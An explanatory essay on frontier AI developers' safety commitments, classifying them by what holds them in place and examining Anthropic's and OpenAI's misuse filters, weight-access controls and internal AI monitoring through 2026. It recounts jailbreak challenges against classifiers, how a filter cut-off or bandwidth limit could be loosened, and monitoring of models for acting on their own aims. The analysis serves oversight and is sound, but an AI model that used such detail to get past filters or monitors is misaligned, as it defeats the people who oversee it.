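# Frontier AI safety commitments: which are enforced by infrastructure and which rest on norms

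## What AI developers have promised and what can hold a promise in place

Frontier AI safety commitments are published statements in which the companies building the most capable AI commit to safety practices. These include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, blocking misuse, giving outside reviewers access and, if necessary, withholding a model. The wording ranges in firmness from "must" to "may". Nearly all of the commitments began as voluntary, which raises the question of what makes a company keep one that becomes inconvenient.

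An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text, code or images. A frontier model is one at the leading edge. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text that companies signed in Seoul, defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the promises companies made there a year earlier, uses a narrower definition. Its clauses about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than any model released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they did not require a company to test a model that matched GPT-4 without surpassing it.

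Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Theft of the weights is a safety problem as well as a loss of trade secrets. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone who holds the weights can undo that training. A developer therefore can't keep a promise to block misuse unless it also keeps the weights secure.

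### Why developers began to make promises

The release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a rush of investment, and critics and governments warned about faked videos and voter manipulation, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). In May 2023, the US president and vice president called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on safety.

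Some researchers worried instead about rare events with enormous death tolls. The Carnegie piece works through one example. Few people have the expertise to make a given biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could coach a beginner step by step, using photographs of their work to diagnose mistakes, would make that expertise available to anyone with an account.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made an influential case for companies to commit to limits tied to abilities that no model yet had. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. It argued that people who expect catastrophe soon and people who think the worry premature could both accept a promise that takes effect only when tests find danger. It also argued that companies could adopt such promises quickly and that regulators could later borrow whatever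 had worked. Such promises also encourage planning, since a developer that has promised strong security by the time a certain ability arrives has to start hiring for it early. Anthropic said that several of its teams had done so.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. The Carnegie Endowment piece, whose author had helped develop the idea, took the same view a year later, arguing that nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

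### From the White House to Seoul to company frameworks

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists these as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

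The signatories agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to involve independent experts in that work. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they agreed to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

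The eight commitments vary widely in how specific they are. The clause on model weights is fairly concrete. It says that only staff whose jobs require access should have it, and that the company should run a programme to detect insider threats. The companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing information. None of the eight specifies a level of danger at which a company would stop, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

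The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at the outset, from a wider spread of countries:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- Canada and France: Cohere and Mistral AI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- China: Zhipu.ai

Four more joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page dates the last additions to 7 February 2025.

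The Seoul commitments added thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds, explain how it chose them, and assess how close its models were to reaching them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below the threshold. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a standing document on severe risks, by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to publicly explain any changes to its approach.

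But each company sets its own risk threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate". The signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public help assess the companies' risks and their adherence to their own frameworks.

The frameworks are the third layer, though the earliest predate Seoul. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Perhaps the policy's most notable feature, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, is a promise to pause scaling or delay release whenever the company's models outpace its safety procedures. METR published its general proposal a week later. According to METR, a good policy should name the abilities that would be too dangerous to handle with current protections, describe those protections, and specify when to test. It should also commit the developer to pausing if protections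 fall behind, and let others check that all this happens.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten were original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Magic. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards on released models and eleven cover the security of weights, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development.

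### The if-then form

The central promise in most of the frameworks is conditional. If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability defined in advance), the developer must put a named safeguard in place, and must delay the model if the safeguard is not ready.

In the Carnegie Endowment's weapons adviser example, the "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a better than one-in-ten chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

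Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed the threshold for helping someone build a weapon, because the decisive experiment would mean asking volunteers to build one. Developers use easier stand-ins, such as biology questions that an expert could answer. A model that does badly on those is probably no substitute for an expert. A good result is much harder to interpret, because the model may have the dangerous ability or may have memorised similar questions. Some developers therefore act when a model comes near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

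The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. This is decent evidence that an if-then promise can change what a company does, at least when the safeguard means extra work and perhaps some annoyed customers. It is weaker evidence that a company would keep a promise that required it to give up a release.

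Both METR and the Carnegie piece allowed for a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards in view of what others do. Without one, a developer that keeps its promise may lose its place to less careful companies. Under METR's conditions, the developer should first exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, including lobbying hard for regulation. It should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is going ahead even though this is no longer safe.

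### Four kinds of hold

An if-then promise can fail at several points, because someone has to run the test, interpret the result honestly and switch the safeguard on. This raises the question of what makes them do so.

Legal scholars faced a similar question in the early days of the internet. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, observed that several forces keep a child from buying pornography in a shop: the law forbids the sale, other adults would shun the seller, and the magazine costs money. Online, software becomes a further force. Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and Social Norms*, explains that law typically applies after someone has acted, whereas code constrains people as they try to act.

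Sorting safety commitments along these lines gives four kinds.

A **system-enforced commitment** is one that a technical control carries out without a fresh human decision each time. Examples include a filter that checks every request to a model and blocks those about culturing a pathogen, and a server that rejects any login not on the access list for the model's weights. The control can be weak, and people do use prompts to get around models' safeguards, but it operates even when nobody is monitoring it.

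An **externally checked commitment** is one that an outsider, such as a government institute or a hired auditor, checks for compliance. The developer can still break it, but the outsider might find out and can tell people. There are not many such outside checkers yet. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessment of compliance with the frameworks was limited and that there was no standard form of audit.

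A developer can break a **legally backed commitment**, but doing so can bring a penalty or court action under a statute, a regulation or company law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

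A **norm-held commitment** is one that nothing prevents a company from breaking. It holds as long as the company's leaders believe in it, the staff would object to dropping it, or the company fears for its reputation. The White House commitments were almost entirely norm-held at the start. Much of the language in the frameworks is too. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" applied to decisions as large as pausing development, often with no indication of who has the final say.

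The backing for a promise can change, and parts of the same promise can end up with different backing. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices align with Californian and European legal requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements, so the law does not enforce them.

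### The company has the keys

A technical control can bind an AI developer's users quite tightly, and most of its staff too, while hardly binding its leadership. The developer writes its own filters, runs them on servers it owns or rents, and employs the engineers who can change them. Technical controls are therefore not simply the strongest of the four ways to hold a promise in place.

Suppose a company has promised to block help with weapons, but its filter keeps blocking legitimate chemists, who switch to a rival. Management wants to loosen the filter. If the promise rests only on a norm, managers may be able to drop it in a meeting, with some embarrassment if anyone notices. If the promise is in a published document, anyone who kept the old copy can see that it was edited. Loosening the filter takes engineering work, but perhaps only an afternoon of it, and outsiders may never learn that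 a setting changed. A system that requires approval from several people makes this harder. G42, for example, lists multi-party access controls among the safeguards for its more dangerous models.

An outside tester with continuing access makes it harder for a company to weaken a filter unnoticed, because the tester may see the change, and at least one other organisation will know if the company ends that access. A statute takes longer still to escape, because a company cannot repeal it. But SB 53 requires a developer to comply with a framework that the developer itself drafts, so a vaguer framework leaves less to enforce. A regulator also has to find out about a breach before it can fine anyone.

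The four kinds therefore differ in how hard it is to abandon a promise, how quickly a company can do it, who would notice, and how many people would have to agree. A kind that is strong in one respect can be weak in another. For example, a filter is far better than a sign at stopping a malicious outsider, but a company may be able to weaken the filter more quietly than it could take down the sign.

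## Sorting the commitments in current frameworks

Those differences suggest four questions to ask about any safety commitment:

1. Does it operate without a fresh decision each time?
2. Who can undo it, and how many people have to agree?
3. How long would undoing it take, and what would it cost?
4. Would anyone outside the company find out?

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which archives goals the company has finished, changed or dropped, includes two research goals that illustrate the first question. One was to verify that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so that the company would notice if an intruder had altered the model. That work led to a system that automatically signs all of the company's internal traffic of model output, and it has already caught one harmless glitch. The other goal was to check samples of training data against Claude's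 Constitution, the published document on how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Someone had to run that check, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping may well have been sensible, but it took only a decision, whereas removing the signing system would take engineering work.

The second question has two answers for most commitments, because a company can change either the text of a promise or what it does under that text. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the text. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Changing a safeguard can require less. Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards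 described in its risk reports, which are periodic published arguments about how much danger its models pose, or to report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On the third question, a board vote evidently isn't very slow, since Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of those revisions tightened the policy. Undoing a safeguard can also save money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that dropped such monitoring would get that capacity back. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights probably costs little once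 the system exists, so there is less reason to remove it.

The answer to the fourth question varies a great deal. Anyone can see that a report is late, but hardly anyone outside a company can see who has access to its servers. Employees can sometimes notice problems that the public can't. Anthropic, for example, shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out something important.

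The answers help sort a commitment as system-enforced, externally checked, legally backed or norm-held. Many commitments have parts that belong in different categories.

### The texts in force in December 2026

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current when the policy page was last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

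Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a separate document for legal purposes. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers further legal requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore not lead to a fine under California law.

The legal document can also be harder to follow over time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the company has withdrawn the first three. Readers can see the company's list of changes but cannot check it against the old texts.

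The wording of a commitment is a poor guide to whether it rests on infrastructure or norms. Zhu ranks commitments from "must" to "may" and counts present-tense statements of practice as the firmest kind. OpenAI's statement that "we do not deploy" certain models without adequate safeguards belongs in that firmest category, yet it depends on a new decision about each model by people who have commercial reasons to release it. Anthropic's commitment on misuse filters allows the details to change, but the filters run on request after request.

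### Ten types of commitment

The table applies the four questions to ten common types of commitment, mostly as Anthropic and OpenAI word them. The answers about time and cost are rough judgements.

| Commitment | Operates without a fresh decision? | Who can undo it | Time and cost of undoing it | Would an outsider find out? | Main hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Yes, for most users | Engineers, with managers' consent | Hours or days; may please customers | Sometimes, by testing the product | System |
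| Weight security | Yes for access locks, no for the standard they must meet | Engineers for a lock; leadership or board for the standard | Days for a lock; one decision for the standard | Rarely, unless someone steals or leaks the weights | System and norm |
| Monitoring of internal AI use | Recording yes, response often no | Managers | Quick; frees computing power | Rarely | System and norm |
| Dangerous-capability tests | No | Managers in charge of a release | Quick; saves time before launch | Partly, if published results have gaps | Norm |
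| Publication of results | No | Executives who approve the report | Immediate; costs reputation | Yes if a report is late, less so if it is thin | Norm, with some law |
| Outside review | No | Executives, sometimes with the board or a trust | One contract | Usually, if the reviewer publishes | External check, where a review happens |
| Holding back a model | No | Chief executive or leadership, under board oversight | One decision; brings in revenue | Only if the company has disclosed the danger | Norm |
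| Staff reporting channels | No | Executives; board for the written policy | Quick; angers staff | Through staff who speak out | Norm |
| Notice of framework changes | No | Whoever publishes the framework | Immediate and nearly free | Yes, by comparing saved copies | Norm, with some law |
| Resources for safety research | No | Executives who set budgets | One budget round; frees staff and computing power | Rarely, unless the company reports on its goals | Norm |

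Only the first three types have a part that operates automatically. The promises that would constrain a company's leaders, such as promises to hold back a model or pay for safety research, depend on those leaders deciding each time to keep them.

### Filters and monitoring

Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, though the specifics may change. These safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used. Anthropic expects its safeguards to be hard to get around but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

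OpenAI promises to "require" safeguards that meet its High standard before outsiders can use a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Its own leadership decides whether the safeguards meet that written standard. Anthropic instead measures its filters against an earlier system, which someone could in principle test side by side with the new one.

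In both cases the filter is system-enforced, but the promise to keep it that good rests on a norm. The filter still leaves some room for human decisions, because Anthropic exempts certain trusted users. Outsiders have a reason to notice if the filter gets worse, because Anthropic pays people who find ways through it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced an automated attack system that had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. If the company relied on that system and phased out its payments to outsiders, fewer people would be in a position to notice a weaker filter.

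Monitoring of AI use inside a company is harder to classify. Anthropic ties its "eyes on everything" plan to the stage at which AI could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company would collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. Once built, the system could keep logging without a fresh decision, but someone would still have to decide what to do about an alert, especially one concerning a senior colleague or a model the company badly wants to use.

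Some internal safeguards are system-enforced, unlike logging, because they block an action outright. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists these safeguards separately from monitoring after the fact. They include sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and classifiers that block certain actions by models in internal use.

Before OpenAI uses any model with High hacking ability internally at large scale, its framework requires safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI describes its practices in more detail in separate posts. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers sandboxes during research and close monitoring during internal use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, describes an expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.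 A company can drop a practice that it has described only in a post without revising its framework.

### Tests, reports and reviewers

OpenAI says it tests the models its framework covers for dangerous abilities during development and before release, so anyone can ask whether a given release has test results. Anthropic is less definite about its tests. It says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its risk reports must present test results for each model they cover, and it promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for danger. Leaving the tests unspecified lets Anthropic replace a bad test with a better one, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that Anthropic skipped one.

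The promise to publish is more exact. Anthropic must issue a risk report every three to six months. It must also separately analyse any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising this to analyse it. The schedule is easy to check, but Anthropic judges what counts as "significantly". It may redact sensitive passages from the public version, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

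Anthropic says only that it "will work toward" making outside review of those reports a regular practice. It must obtain a review when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and its redactions must be so heavy that a reader could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. The scaling officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition.

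Under the current text, the trust can also ask for a review at any time and has to approve the choice of reviewers, and management cannot override either power. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside check roughly once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check does not cover whether its judgements about danger were right, so a company could pass after following the procedures and reaching a bad conclusion.

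OpenAI's framework is looser on this point. The company takes feedback from academics, independent experts and government "where appropriate" when deciding which abilities to track. This gives outsiders a chance to influence the decision, but no power to check afterwards whether OpenAI kept its commitments.

### Promises that depend on leadership

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on when to hold back a model. Anthropic promises to delay models that could automate AI research in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's basic rule doesn't mention rivals.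 At its Critical level of danger, the company must "halt further development" until adequate safeguards are specified, and OpenAI writes that specification itself.

None of this operates automatically. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model to strengthen its protections against hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). People decided to start the delay and will decide when it ends. OpenAI's rule stopped being hypothetical in September, when the company's *Path to Astra* named Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, for hacking.

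Staff reporting channels also rest on norms, though Anthropic has given them more structure than most of its other promises of this kind. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and have more than one person to report to, including an executive who does not answer to the scaling officer. If the report is about the scaling officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on the reports, whether or not they turn out to be true. The public is less likely to hear of a serious breach, because Anthropic says only that it "may" give public notice.

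Companies differ widely in how they announce changes to their frameworks. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. It usually also publishes a redline, a copy with every text change marked. In May 2026, however, Anthropic's list (Anthropic, 2026) had no redline for version 3.0, the most thorough rewrite. xAI, by contrast, has published five versions, and Zhu found no account of what had changed in any of the four revisions. Google DeepMind has published four versions, and Meta and OpenAI two each.

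The law enforces part of this promise. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give each update to the EU's AI Office. As Zhu points out, neither rule requires a company to list every change to its commitments, so a full redline is still voluntary.

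Of the ten commitments, the one on resources for safety research is the least binding. Anthropic publishes dated goals but describes them as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. On 5 May 2026, it moved the deadline for one security project from 15 May to 30 September so that it could put the resources into other security work. The reason was respectable and the company announced the change, but nobody outside the company had the power to object. Axios reported that OpenAI said in August it was devoting more computing power to research on how its models reason, but nothing in that announcement stopped OpenAI from reversing the increase in a later budget.

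These arrangements depend heavily on the good faith of the people in charge. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's central principle is trust, since Anthropic can change the policy at any time. That seems right for decisions about whether to train or release a model, but a little too sweeping for the whole policy. For instance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over outside reviews gives someone other than management a say until the board changes the text.

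### One promise taken apart

"We will protect our weights" sounds like a single promise, but it has at least three parts.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for technical controls on employee access to model weights. Under the plan, an employee who needs access gives a reason, confirms their identity with a hardware device and gets a colleague's approval. The system then grants temporary access with the narrowest permissions that will do the job. Nobody has standing, high-level access, and a second person must review any change to the production code that enforces these rules.

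This control is system-enforced. A colleague decides whether to approve each request, but the system blocks access without that approval, and nobody has to decide each time whether the rule applies. Undoing the control would take at least two people, one to write the code and one to review it, and perhaps more if the security team had to agree. An outsider would probably never know it had been undone.

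The second part is the standard the control must meet, meaning which thieves it has to stop. A control that stops a curious employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic promises to keep security at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND at which even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get the weights. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting that level on its own. OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard for such models, both during development and after release.

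No machine enforces a standard of this kind, so someone has to judge whether the controls meet it. If an outside security tester did so, this part of the promise would be externally checked. It could also be legally backed, if the company put the same standard in the document it publishes to comply with California's law. Without either, it rests on the judgement of the company's own staff.

The third part is the decision to keep the standard where it is. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers were more likely to come from people tricking a model into misbehaving than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The company could have narrowed the standard without changing any of its security controls. At Anthropic this part rests on norms, though the board has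 to approve a change and the company has to publish it.

The three parts can also fail separately. Engineers could weaken a lock without changing the written standard, and readers of the policy would see no difference. A company could also keep both the lock and the standard unchanged while its models became far more dangerous, until the protection was no longer adequate. Calling weight security "system-enforced" without saying which part is meant therefore overstates how much of the promise the system enforces.

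### Controls that outsiders cannot confirm

How that first part is classified depends on whether the control exists. Anthropic called its descriptions of its access system "non-binding" and said that many of the security measures on its list were already in place, without saying which. The August 2026 Risk Report has a section on weight security among its blocking measures, so the company evidently has some such controls. But the promise in the policy refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls", so a reader cannot tell from it whether two-person approval is among them.

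Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed description of a security control can help an attacker. But outsiders can't tell a control that exists from one that a company only says it has. The cautious approach is to treat an unconfirmed control as resting on norms and reclassify it when better evidence appears. This will sometimes be unfair to a company that has built good security without disclosing the details.

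The same uncertainty affects internal monitoring. A company might log every action its AI agents take, or only those on certain systems, and call either one monitoring. It matters just as much who can switch the logging off, because a manager who can do so without anyone else's approval is much less constrained than one who needs the security team's consent. Anthropic's outside reviewers are supposed to see risk reports with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights, which should settle some of these questions. But reading in a report that access requires two people's approval does not show whether one person could get in alone.

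## Commitments built into technical systems

Outsiders know much more about misuse filters than about the security of model weights or the monitoring of AI agents inside a company. Anthropic has published test results for its filters and paid outside testers to attack them. For the other two controls, the public mostly relies on the company's own descriptions.

### How a misuse filter decides

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, check the user's prompt and the model's answer. In the design Anthropic outlined in October 2024, the classifier that checks the answer updates its score as the model produces each token, which is a word or part of a word. It can therefore stop a dangerous answer partway, and ordinary users don't have to wait while it checks the whole text.

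Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a two-stage system that takes less. Lightweight classifiers screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. According to the United Nations University, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the larger classifier 45%.

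Suppose the probe scores an exchange at 0.9 and the larger classifier scores it at 0.4. The combined score is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.675, so the filter blocks the answer if the cut-off is 0.6 but lets it through if the cut-off is 0.7. These scores and cut-offs are invented, but they show that an engineer can loosen the filter by changing one number, without changing either classifier or the published policy.

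### What the filters stop and what they cost

Anthropic reported that in automated tests of the first version, attempts to trick Claude succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. It also reported that the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

Human attackers did better than the automated tests might suggest. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a demonstration system with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions, and another came close to one. The other two needed several attacks. Anthropic worries most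 about universal jailbreaks because they pose the greatest risk of real harm. The filter evidently made attacks much more laborious but did not prevent them all.

The two-stage version did better on both counts. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. That result would still hold if an attacker had got detailed answers to five of the eight. The new system needs a fortieth of the computing that a single classifier reading every exchange would need. That baseline comes from the same paper, so the comparison doesn't mean that the original 23.7% has shrunk by a factor of forty.

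The filter's lower cost helps the commitment as well as the product, because managers have less to gain from loosening a filter that is inexpensive to run and rarely interferes with normal use.

Anthropic has also been trying to find weaknesses faster. In its roadmap, it aimed to develop a red-teaming method, probably largely automated, that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty combined. It hoped this would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers.

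Even if a filter outperforms the bounty hunters, it may not withstand the best attackers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi interprets the company's August 2026 report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A comparison with the institute's best attacks would be a harder test.

### Eleven months without the filter

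These figures apply only when the filter is running, and for some traffic it wasn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most serious failure in the August report. Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers.

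About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, often without checks that would have stopped even a fairly unskilled person with bad intentions. The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious traffic, so no reviewer would have received a warning.

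Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with potential for both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

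That is fairly reassuring about those conversations but much less reassuring about the control. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely to exist, and raised its assessment of the risk posed by its models from "very low" in February to "low".

Some exemptions are legitimate, because safety testers need to see what a model can do without its filter and some biologists need answers that the filter would block. In 2024, Anthropic planned to make up for the weaker filter by vetting such partners for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their work. The exemption applied on the contractor platforms without adequate vetting. This required no change to the safety framework, and someone reading the framework could not have noticed it.

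A company can also weaken a safeguard by changing the threshold that triggers it. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that help create new chemical or biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the change would better track the threat it was concerned about. The Next Web reports that Anthropic assessed its own models as possibly giving such attackers significant help but not meeting the new threshold.

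The revision is defensible. Scarce expertise may well be the main obstacle to a new weapon, and thezvi accepts this as the primary scenario but worries about other routes. However, even without any change to the filters, the new wording can delay stronger safeguards for a model that might have required them under the old wording.

### Locks on the weights

Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, employees get temporary access to model weights only after an identity check and a colleague's approval. Further controls limit what an intruder who gets past these checks can transfer out of the company's systems.

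ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity reading of Anthropic's report, lists ten such controls that the report names. Access to model weights requires two-party approval. Staff use hardware security keys on authorised devices, and holders of privileged cloud accounts have to prove their identity again every hour. Computers run only approved software. The network is divided into segments, cloud storage is restricted by location, and the system rejects privileged operations from unapproved places. Anthropic also monitors centrally for unusual activity.

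The remaining control is a limit on outgoing bandwidth, which works because weights are very large files. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes a second. Copying it out would take more than two days, during which the monitoring could detect the theft. If someone raised the limit a hundredfold for a legitimate transfer and forgot to lower it, the same theft would take about 33 minutes. These numbers are also invented, because real ones would help thieves.

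The list is more informative than the policy's reference to "noteworthy" controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without saying which. It has published no success rates for its security controls comparable to those for its filters. Its 2024 plan included hiring outside experts to attempt break-ins and planting fake weights to expose intruders, so the company may have such results.

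It is also less clear than before who can change these settings. The 2024 plan required production code to be reviewed before it could affect access to weights. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and thezvi infers from the Risk Report that humans no longer do most of the code reviews. It is unclear whether this includes reviews of the code that guards the weights, but if it does, one copy of Claude may be reviewing code that another copy wrote.

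Good security takes both staff time and computing, but the staff time is easier to see. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left their usual work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work.

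The effort reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both changes are improvements. But Anthropic had planned in October 2024 to remove standing, high-level access to its weights, and eighteen months later it was still reducing standing access to the systems around them, so a published plan is poor evidence that a control is complete.

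### The May 2025 change to the security standard

Security safeguards also depend on which attackers they are meant to stop, and in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed that group for its ASL-3 security standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, meaning very capable employees working, willingly or not, for a foreign government. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

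This dropped two groups from the standard: skilled employees with no government behind them, such as an engineer who wants money or revenge, and employees who are not especially sophisticated but whom a government has recruited or coerced. The standard still covered less capable employees acting for themselves.

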